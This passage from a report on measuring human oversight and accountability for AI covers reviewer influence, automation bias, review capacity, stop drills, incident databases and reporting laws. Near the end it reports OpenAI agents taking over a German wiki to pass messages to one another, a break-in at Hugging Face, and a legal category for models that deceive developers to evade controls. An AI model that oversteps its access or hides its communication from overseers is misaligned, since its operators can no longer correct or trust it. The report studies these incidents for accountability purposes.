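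Suppose the benefits system recommends refusal in half the cases and approval in the other half, and the reviewer overrides 3.5% of each. Approvals and refusals are still equally common after review, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the final decision has a 3.5% chance of differing from it. The remaining uncertainty is −0.035 log₂ 0.035 − 0.965 log₂ 0.965, or about 0.22 bits, so the reviewer's share is 22%. With an override rate of 10%, it would be 47%.

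The formula doesn't account for whether the reviewer's decisions were correct. A reviewer who made 35 good overrides and one who made 35 bad ones would both get 22%. A reviewer who decided by tossing a coin would get 100%, because the decisions would be independent of the system's output. One who reversed every recommendation would get 0%, because the output would still completely determine the decision. A share near zero therefore suggests that review may be a formality, but a high share isn't evidence of good review.

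Douer and Meyer used the formula to predict how much a rational person would contribute alongside machines of different quality. They measured quality as sensitivity, the ability to tell real cases from false ones. When the machine's sensitivity was more than twice the person's, the person's predicted contribution fell below 20%. They argue that a rule to keep a human "in the loop" can therefore be misleading, since a person may have the final say but almost no influence on the result.

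The model also gives the same share to a person who must approve each action and to one who can only stop actions that otherwise go ahead. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this result depends on leaving out time. In practice, a guard who must approve a call to the police can delay it by doing nothing, while a guard who has to cancel the call can be too late.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students. The students played factory inspectors who identified defective items by their length, with help from a red or green light. Some did an easy version of the task and others a hard one, and each student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate light.

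| Student's own ability | Light | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The largest difference is in the second row. Students who were poor at the task but had an accurate light contributed almost four times as much as they should have, because they overestimated their ability. They would have done better by following the light. An organisation that encouraged its reviewers to "take more ownership" could get the same result.

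Students also rated how much they had contributed, and their ratings followed the measured shares fairly closely. Even those who contributed too much to the decisions seemed to know roughly how much they were contributing. Because Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of figures before comparing them, the match shows only that students sensed when their share was larger or smaller. They might not have been able to give an accurate percentage.

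Other people judge a person's share of responsibility less well. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one participant did the task while another watched. The two mostly agreed about who contributed what, but those doing the task tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system instead of their own limitations, and observers didn't take enough account of how capable the system was. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may similarly blame users who were right to trust a system, which is one way to create a moral crumple zone. An evaluator who interviews only managers about a reviewer's role will probably get an exaggerated account of it.

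### Rules that assume people can do it

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policies from around the world, mostly from before the current generation of AI. They consisted of 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment in the US. Some allowed the use of an algorithm only with a human decision-maker. For example, Washington State allowed its agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

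Green found that human oversight policies rarely cited evidence that people could do what the policies asked, and that most of the available research suggested they couldn't. The policies could then do harm by making a flawed algorithm acceptable once someone was assigned to check it, and by letting that person take the blame when it failed. This is an important objection to the view that oversight must be in place before other safeguards can work.

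Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it depends on tests that resemble the real job. A reviewer who does well in a two-hour trial may do much worse after six months of seeing the algorithm give correct outputs.

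### Recruiters and lenders who knew the AI discriminated

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report one of the largest experiments on this question, which they ran for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to measure how good an employee or borrower each person would be.

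The team then trained two kinds of AI system to predict the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither. Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking were each shown 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. About a third of them worked alone, a third had advice from a fair system and a third from a generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked did well.

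The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one. Those who worked without either system slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair system favoured neither gender, and those who used the generic one discriminated against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the fair one did not remove bias by nationality.

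Two details matter for Article 14. Gaudeul and colleagues had told participants that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate, so awareness of the risk wasn't enough to prevent discrimination. Participants also often disagreed with the systems. Even when a system graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at overrides would have seen very active oversight and missed the discrimination it failed to prevent.

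Participants overrode the advice partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

The experiment made oversight harder than it would be in some real jobs. The overseers saw the same facts as the AI, so they could add only their own judgement. They were also paid for picking good performers, and the generic systems predicted performance better than the fair ones, so the overseers had a financial reason to follow discriminatory advice. Real recruiters can phone a referee and have to consider discrimination law, but many also have targets to meet, which could likewise push them to follow discriminatory advice.

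### When oversight improved results

Newer studies are more encouraging, but the results depend on what they compare. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. However, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

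If doctors perform better with AI than without it, that is good news for a patient choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that the doctor makes the AI safer, which is what a hospital claims when it calls the doctor a safeguard. To test that claim, an evaluator needs to measure the performance of the person alone, the system alone and both together. Gaube and colleagues describe three forms of effective oversight: detecting the system's errors, taking over when it fails, and "synergy", in which the pair outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. They treat synergy as the most demanding of the three.

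In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 ÷ 560). That figure probably understates the danger, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Time pressure did not make such switches more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

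There is clearer evidence that people improve the results of AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several systems, including Magentic-UI, in which a person and an agent working together did better than the agent alone. A person who asks an agent to book a trip knows things the agent doesn't, such as which compromises are acceptable. More capable agents have since overtaken the ones in those studies, so the size of the improvement may have changed.

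Who takes part in an experiment also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer and little knowledge of the subject, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. People paid per task have an incentive to accept the AI's answer without checking it. The survey suggests that the lack of incentive to answer correctly explains much of the bias in earlier experiments, although thirteen studies that differ in many other ways can't prove it.

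According to *Trusting the Tool*, people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Explanations help when an answer is much easier to check than to work out, but can otherwise make over-reliance worse. In *The Parliament Magazine*, researchers who want the AI Act to require oversight tests report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice. They also mention UK child welfare workers who did correct an algorithm's mistakes.

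The most plausible explanation for these mixed results is that people contribute when they know something the system doesn't or can easily check its answer. A social worker who has visited the family is in that position, but the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment weren't. This explanation also fits Douer and Meyer's model, in which a person with independent information has more to contribute. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. It would be unwise to assume that a published catch rate applies to a particular hospital or benefits office without testing it there.

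### Does the capacity to correct grow with the volume?

A reviewer who does well with 1,000 decisions may be overwhelmed by 10,000. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* proposes a measure called "accountability elasticity", which is how far an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes grows as the system does more. It borrows the term from economics but gives no formula. The usual economic one would be

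**elasticity = percentage growth in capacity ÷ percentage growth in decisions**

An elasticity of 1 means review capacity grows in proportion to the number of decisions. The benefits office would fall short of this if it expanded from 1,000 decisions a month to 10,000 but only went from two reviewers to three.

| | Before | After | Growth | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per month | 1,000 | 10,000 | 900% | – |
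| Hours of review | 150 | 225 | 50% | 0.06 |
| Appeals it can hear | 20 | 40 | 100% | 0.11 |
| Managers who can switch the system off | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |

Time per decision falls from nine minutes to 81 seconds. If the system still gets 5% of decisions wrong, the number of errors rises from 50 to 500, and the share of them for which the office can hear appeals falls from 40% to 8%. The office could still truthfully claim that "a trained officer reviews every decision".

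Stanford Law School suggests asking what would happen if use increased a hundredfold. The three reviewers would then have about eight seconds per decision. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly took even less time, an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, with a system that let them deny claims in batches.

Elasticity needn't be 1 for every mechanism. One manager can switch off a system that makes 10,000 decisions as easily as one that makes 1,000, as long as somebody can reach the manager. And if 400 of the 500 errors come from a single misread form, one software fix can prevent all 400 from recurring next month. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns and redesign the system. A low elasticity for review is more worrying if nobody is doing systemic oversight, and less worrying if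 the system's error rate has fallen as its use has grown.

An office can also review only the riskiest cases, but it has to find out how many cases that is. An AI system's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many reviewers a deployer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 10,000 tasks a month, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which would take 144 hours at nine minutes each, or almost two more reviewers working the benefits office's hours.

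AI agents add to the workload because reviewing only the result may catch an error too late. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that output review does not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to assess what an agent is doing while it runs. If an agent takes 40 steps to pay an invoice, checking only the last step won't recover a mistaken payment. The evaluator should count the points at which the agent must wait for a person and measure how long that person usually takes to respond.

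### Evidence that someone has used the power to stop

An overseer can notice an error and have time to correct it, but still lack the authority to do so. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that organisations publish evidence that somebody can stop their AI systems. The paper is mainly about the companies that build the most capable models, but it proposes that any organisation that uses AI in its decisions answer the same questions.

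A satisfactory answer would include the name of a person with the authority to decide, the date the arrangement began, and a number that outsiders can measure. It would also show that somebody has used the power to stop the system, or has tested that power in front of an independent observer. If neither has happened, the organisation should admit it. Until one of these has happened, Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the power to stop the system an unproven claim.

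They advise against treating the number of stops as a score. No stops in a year might mean a safe system or frightened staff, and 30 might mean a careful organisation or a terrible system. They think counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, before a stop became necessary, is more informative. The challenge has to be on record before the decision takes effect, since an objection written up afterwards couldn't have changed anything. The person who objects also needs protection, like workers on a Toyota production line, who can halt the line without being punished.

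This is a better test than asking for a policy document, but an organisation could still game it by raising trivial objections and accepting them all, which would inflate the count of changed decisions. An evaluator should read a random sample of the challenges and ask what would have happened without them. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on fifty older mechanisms, such as trading halts on stock exchanges, but don't show that organisations which publish these answers cause less harm.

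Where nobody has yet had to stop a system, a drill is the most direct way to get evidence that they could. A school district could send a test alert through its gun detector, cancel it a minute later, and time each handoff until the cancellation reaches the officers on patrol, who would know that drills take place but not when. If the cancellation reached the officers before they arrived at the school in only 12 of 20 drills, it would have failed in 40% of them, and the timings would show which handoff delayed it. For an agent that handles payments, the drill should also check whether the system halts in a safe state, which Article 14 calls for, because a half-finished transfer may not be safe.

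## Counting what happens after incidents

A drill can show whether an organisation can stop an AI system. To learn what organisations do after a real harm, researchers use incident databases, which collect reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems allegedly harming someone or nearly doing so. The number of incidents is a poor guide to accountability, so an evaluator learns more by recording what people did after each one, using the same fields every time, and comparing similar cases.

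In 2023, students at Westfield High School in New Jersey allegedly circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The table's coding of this case is based on the account in *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

| Field | What to record | Westfield |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Who built the system | Unknown |
| Deployer | Who put it to use | Unknown |
| Harmed group | Who suffered, and whether they were users | More than 30 girls, according to one of them; not as users |
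| Response from those responsible | What they explained or changed, and when | None |
| Response from others | What victims, police, regulators or lawmakers did | Parents organised, police investigated, and lawmakers promised or reintroduced bills |
| Redress | What the harmed people obtained | The school dealt with deleting the images; a victim complained of a lack of legal recourse |

Researchers should code harmed people separately from users. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the harmed child is often neither the account holder nor the user. A company could answer every complaint from its account holders and still leave such a child with no one to complain to.

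### Five official responses

Richards, Benn and Zilka studied the AI Incident Database (AIID), which its founders modelled on aviation safety databases. In March 2025, the AIID held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Members of the public were harmed in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%, with some incidents counted in more than one group. The developer and the deployer were the same in almost 45% of incidents. Neither was known in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of a person.

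In 2023 the database's editors began tagging reports that contain a response to an incident. They define a response as a public, official statement from someone allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents (5% of the total). Richards and colleagues read all the reports on those 48 incidents and found that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the definition.

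Many of the tagged reports described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator, often to blame a customer or supplier, as Epic did over its sepsis model. Only five were official responses that the responsible party had volunteered. They concerned cases such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but said little about what they would do differently.

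The paper gives the count of official responses as "5 out of the 64 reports" in one place and 5 of 163 in another. Only the second fits its other figures, since 158 ÷ 163 is 97%, while 59 ÷ 64 is 92%. The paper also says that 3.4% of reports submitted since tagging began are responses, but 163 is 3.4% of all 4,743 reports, including those from before 2023. The share since tagging began is probably higher.

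### Does it help to know who is responsible?

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible party is not associated with better accountability. Their main evidence is that incidents with the same developer and deployer make up 45% of the database but 33% of the incidents with responses, while incidents where neither is known make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. Converting these percentages into approximate counts gives a response rate for each group.

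| Who was known | Incidents | With a tagged response | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was also the deployer | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Neither was known | 90 | 14 | 16% |
| All other incidents | 439 | 18 | 4.1% |

An incident with no known party was about four times as likely to have a tagged response as one where the developer was also the deployer, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But when no developer or deployer was known, the responses came from victims, police and politicians, who were demanding accountability rather than providing it.

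Counting only official responses wouldn't make the comparison fair either. An unidentified party can't publish an official response without identifying itself, so the rate for the second row would be zero by definition. The looser definition of a response, by contrast, favours incidents with no known party.

The groups also contain different kinds of incidents. Most of the incidents with no known party involve deepfakes, including sexual images of schoolgirls, while the others include chatbots, car crashes and misleading videos on TikTok. People might react more strongly to the deepfakes even if everyone knew who had made them. The label "no known party" can also be misleading, because a social media company that spread a deepfake is easy to identify but often isn't listed in the developer or deployer field.

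The figures do seem to support a weaker claim, that knowing who is responsible is not enough to get a response. Around 417 incidents had an identified organisation or person in both roles and no tagged response, though the editors may have missed some responses. A researcher could test whether knowing who is responsible helps by comparing deepfake cases at schools where police found the maker with similar cases where they didn't, and checking what the victims obtained in each.

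Richards and colleagues compare how companies responded to different incidents. When Microsoft's chatbot harmed users, the company published a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened an investigation within a month. The researchers suggest that organisations can put more pressure on a technology company than users can. This is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. They also found some responses from large developers that ran the chatbot themselves, but none when another business had deployed the developer's language model. This pattern would matter a great deal if it held in a larger sample, because many products now run on another company's model.

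The public can also blame different parties for similar accidents. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists blamed Tesla instead of the driver, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. An evaluator comparing crashes should therefore record who or what the car hit.

### Who gets into the database

All of these rates describe reported incidents. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and almost all the reports in the AIID are in English. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, which may partly reflect the interests of a small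 team of editors.

Media coverage can distort response rates even more than it distorts the number of incidents. Suppose 1,000 people suffer harm and 50 of them sue. Newspapers cover 40 of the lawsuits and 50 of the other 950 cases. A database built from the news would show that 44% of harmed people sued (40 ÷ 90), when the real figure is 5%.

Incident counts also don't account for how much each system is used. If one chatbot appears in 30 incidents and another in 10, the first could be more dangerous or could just have ten times as many users. The Transparency Index showed that developers seldom publish the usage figures needed to tell which.

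*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that under-reporting is so widespread that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. Ecologists estimate how much two counts have missed by checking how much they overlap. If one database has 1,000 incidents, another has 1,500 and 300 are in both, the estimated total is 1,000 × 1,500 ÷ 300 = 5,000. Together the two databases hold 2,200 different incidents, so they would be missing 2,800. This assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than others to be in the other. Since both databases rely on the news, famous cases tend to appear in both, so the estimate will usually be too low.

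### Response rates in three collections

The other two large collections are the AIAAIC Repository, which also depends on submissions and editors, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which groups news stories from around the world. Their definitions of an incident also differ. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out that some definitions include harm that nearly happened, while others require actual harm.

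In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues took one news article for each entry in all three collections and used a language model to list everything anyone did in response to the incident.

| Collection | What counts as an incident | Entries studied | Entries with a reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | 1,200 | 1,136 (95%) |
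| AIAAIC | A public event that causes harm or could cause it | 1,478 | 1,218 (82%) |
| OECD AIM | An event that leads to one of a list of harms; possible future harms are a separate category | 7,027 | 4,548 (65%) |

By this count, 95% of AIID entries have a response, compared with 5% of incidents in 2025 by the editors' tags. The database grew between the two counts, but they differ mainly because Popchanovska and colleagues included investigations, lawsuits, apologies and promises, whoever made them. A published response rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whose responses count and which actions qualify.

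The model gave the label "No mitigation taken" both to articles that reported no response and to articles that did not describe an AI incident, so the lower rate for the OECD collection doesn't show that the organisations in it are less responsive. Popchanovska and colleagues also did not remove duplicates, so an incident that appears in all three collections can count three times in their totals.

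They then sorted the responses into types. Depending on the collection, courts, police or regulators acted in 33.5% to 44.6% of the entries they classified, and somebody restricted or withdrew the system in 19.5% to 25.2%. Denial or avoidance appeared in 3.3% to 4.4%, which is probably too low because the news rarely covers companies that ignore complaints.

Financial and market measures appeared in 12.6% to 15.8% of classified entries. This is not a compensation rate, because the category also includes removing an app from a store and refusing to sell a product to the police. One of the paper's worked examples also puts a regulator's fine in this category, although the paper's written rules assign fines to another. None of these measures necessarily gets money to a harmed person. The articles may also miss private settlements, so the share of people who received compensation could be higher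 or lower than this range.

The labels are fairly reliable. Two people who independently labelled 300 entries agreed with a kappa of 0.76, and the model's agreement with each of them was slightly higher. In a separate check, 87% of the actions the model extracted were faithful to the article. Most of the errors dropped a hedge, for example by stating a company's reported action as fact.

### What companies report about themselves

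Companies whose shares trade in the United States must tell investors about risks that could matter to them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures to measure how often companies report their own incidents. They merged the three collections into 9,001 incidents, removed duplicates, and found 1,901 involving a company with filings from both before and after the event. The company reported the incident in 33 of these cases (1.7%).

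That figure doesn't measure how often companies broke the law, because they may not have to tell investors about an incident that is unlikely to affect the company's value, such as one misleading answer from a chatbot at a company the size of Alphabet. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is because nobody in particular can sue over harms to society. In Bovens's terms, the investors are a forum, but they ask about their money rather than about the people harmed.

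Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, checked 480 incidents from 2020 onwards in the AI Incident Database for signs of reporting to regulators. They found no evidence of a serious-incident report in 82.9% of the cases where they thought the EU AI Act's reporting duty was relevant. This is weak evidence of under-reporting, because the duty did not apply when most of these incidents happened, and because the researchers searched news articles for keywords, which would miss a confidential report to an authority.

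Mumtaz and colleagues also found that organisations' own monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers found the rest. The organisation seemed to comply at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of those 24 incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they judged compliance with that rule partly by how an incident came to light, so much of this difference comes from the method. Companies may also fix many of the problems they detect before any journalist hears of them.

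### Duties to report

Mandatory reporting could solve some of these problems because it doesn't depend on a journalist's interest. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines as 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

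This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, so few providers are likely to be filing such reports yet. When they do, the reports will go to the authorities, not the public.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that it had received such a report from OpenAI, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it on time.

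Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, had discovered the takeover. A company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed, and automated monitoring misses many. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of such incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises this definition as too narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury caused by a stolen model. The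 fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and it is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI or showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the state laws. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable in the EU, although similar ones in future may not be. The same incident could therefore be counted in the EU but not in California.

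The California office has an online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The law firm Sidley notes that the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The state's anonymised annual reports, which must begin by 1 January 2027 according to Fisher Phillips, another law firm, should give the first indication of how many are filed. If the first annual report lists no incidents, it could be because nothing serious happened, because developers missed or hid serious incidents, or because the law's definition of an incident excluded them. The state could help readers tell these apart by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many it rejected as outside the definition.

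Confidential reports can still help a regulator, but a regulator is only one of the bodies a developer may have to answer to. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse an incident or hold the developer accountable when the records stay inside the company.

Two other American schemes cover particular products. In 2021 the road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. Makers of medical devices, including those with AI, must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have contributed to. Neither kind of report establishes that the AI was at fault.

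A higher count of crash reports can also be a sign of better reporting. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data automatically will hear about more crashes than a rival that waits for drivers to call, so it will look more dangerous. To compare them fairly, an evaluator needs to know how many miles were driven with the system on and how each company learns about crashes. Device reports depend on somebody suspecting the software, which is hard when the failure is an alert that never appeared.

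### Measuring redress

Incident collections and mandatory reports mostly show what organisations and authorities did. An evaluator can use three measures to find out what the people who were harmed received.

| Measure | Calculation | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Share compensated | People paid ÷ all the harmed people identified | Treating a confidential outcome as no payment |
| Time to answer | Median days from complaint to a reply that gives reasons | Leaving out complaints that nobody answered |
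| Share reversed on appeal | Decisions reversed ÷ appeals decided | Ignoring people who never appealed |

The first measure, the share of harmed people who were compensated, often has to be a range. If 12 of 100 harmed people received money, 68 did not and 20 signed confidential agreements, the share is between 12% and 32%. Recording how much each person received compared with their loss is also useful, since a €10 voucher would otherwise count the same as full repayment.

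The second measure should not count an automatic acknowledgement as an answer. Suppose a company receives ten complaints and answers four of them, after 5, 8, 12 and 15 days. If the other six people are still waiting after 90 days, the median wait for all ten is at least 90 days, but the company could advertise an average of 10 days by counting only the complaints it answered.

Whether a company's response counts as quick or slow also depends on which event the delay is measured from. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI publicly explained its part five days later. In the wiki case, OpenAI confirmed on 5 September what its agents had done in the spring, but according to TNW, Reuters established that the company's leaders had known for weeks. An evaluator should therefore record the dates of the harm, its discovery, the first complaint and the first explanation.

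The reversal rate is the easiest to misread. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people, 40 of them appeal, and the office reverses 24 of those refusals. The reversal rate is 60%, which could suggest either that the appeals process works well or that the original decisions were poor. But only 24% of the people wrongly refused got the right decision. Of the other 76, 60 never appealed. To estimate how many such cases there are, an evaluator has to recheck a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

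Evaluators should date and record corrections to a system separately from payments, because either can happen without the other. Allmendinger and colleagues mention that the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. A court approved Meta's $650 million privacy settlement eight months before the company switched off face recognition on Facebook in November 2021. The settlement compensated people for what had already happened, while the shutdown protected them from further harm.

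## Asking experts and the public who should answer

Records of payments and corrections show who has answered for a harm, while surveys and experiments measure who people think should prevent it, explain it or take the blame. Even if nine in ten parents at Kenwood said that Omnilert should explain the false alert, the students would still need a forum that could make the company do so.

Public opinion has a more direct effect in American jury trials, where ordinary people can decide who was at fault and therefore who pays. Several of the experiments below use mock jurors for this reason. But a mock juror reads a short account of a case alone and online, without hearing witnesses or having to persuade other jurors.

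### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them. The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Hung and colleagues used the same panel's ratings of economic sectors.

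The experts considered 24 risks, including fraud and environmental harm, and seven kinds of actor. For each risk, they rated each kind of actor's vulnerability and responsibility separately, from 1 to 5. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Vulnerability covered how exposed an actor is to a risk and how badly the harm would affect it. Responsibility combined obligation (whether the actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (whether it contributes to the harm). Because the experts gave one rating for all three, a 4 doesn't show which of them it reflects. A regulator that has a duty to act but did nothing to cause a harm could get a 4, and so could a developer that caused the harm but can no longer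 change the model because others have downloaded it. Anyone tracing a particular harm would need to distinguish these cases.

The paper's text gives the median ratings as ranges because they vary from risk to risk. The last column shows the vulnerability rating minus the responsibility rating, calculated from the ends of each range.

| Actor | Vulnerability | Responsibility | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
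| Affected people | 4–5 | 2–3 | +1 to +3 |
| Users | 4–5 | At most 3 | At least +1 |
| General-purpose developers | 3–4 | 4–5 | −2 to 0 |

Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4–5 for responsibility. The figure for users is less certain than it looks, because the paper's discussion describes their responsibility as "moderate to high" for many risks. If users were rated 4 on both scales, the difference would be 0. The category is also broad, since a bank that relies on a credit model it bought counts as a user, while the person it refuses a loan counts as an affected person.

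The differences indicate which rating is higher, but not by how much. The step from "minimally" to "moderately" responsible may be larger or smaller than the step from "highly" to "extremely" vulnerable, and a 4 on one scale need not equal a 4 on the other. Subtracting medians can also hide what individual experts thought. Suppose one expert gives affected people 5 for both vulnerability and responsibility, another gives them 4 and 1, and a third gives them 2 for both. The medians are 4 and 2, so the difference is 2, although two of the three experts saw no difference. The team has published its data, so a researcher could calculate each expert's own difference before summarizing them.

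### How much the experts agreed

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. (Their supplement gives the second threshold as 50%.) By this rule, the panel reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median vulnerability rating was 5, but on only 14% of those where it was 3.

The rule probably explains part of the difference, though experts may well also agree more about extreme cases. If the median is 5, about half the experts or more chose 5, so the second condition is already met or nearly met. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that kind of agreement, so the lack of consensus in the middle of the scale isn't good evidence that experts are confused about those cases.

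Some experts disagreed on principle. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than general-purpose developers, comparing AI to a knife and saying that if manufacturers were held responsible for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives. Another thought that infrastructure providers should be given more responsibility than they usually get, because many developers switch on a cloud company's bias detection and trust it to work. Saeri and colleagues point out that more data can't settle these disagreements, because they depend on how much weight people give to distant causes compared with close ones.

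The panel also consisted of people who study or manage AI risks rather than people whom AI systems had harmed. Of those who gave an employer, about 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies building the most capable models. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Of the 826 people invited directly by the team or nominated by colleagues, 163 took part. Experts who worry about AI may have been more likely to accept, although it isn't obvious how that would affect their views on who should act.

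The result is still useful as a record of what informed people expect. Laws and guidelines mention developers and deployers about equally often, so the panel's emphasis on developers of general-purpose AI doesn't simply repeat those documents. An evaluator could cite the result to justify asking a developer for an account, but not as evidence that the developer has a duty to give one.

### Does the mismatch weaken incentives?

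MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "a responsibility gap" for the mismatch between the actors best placed to prevent harm and those who suffer most from it. According to the site, this mismatch leaves the actors best placed to prevent harm with too little incentive to do so. This differs from the gap Matthias described, because the experts had no trouble naming who should act.

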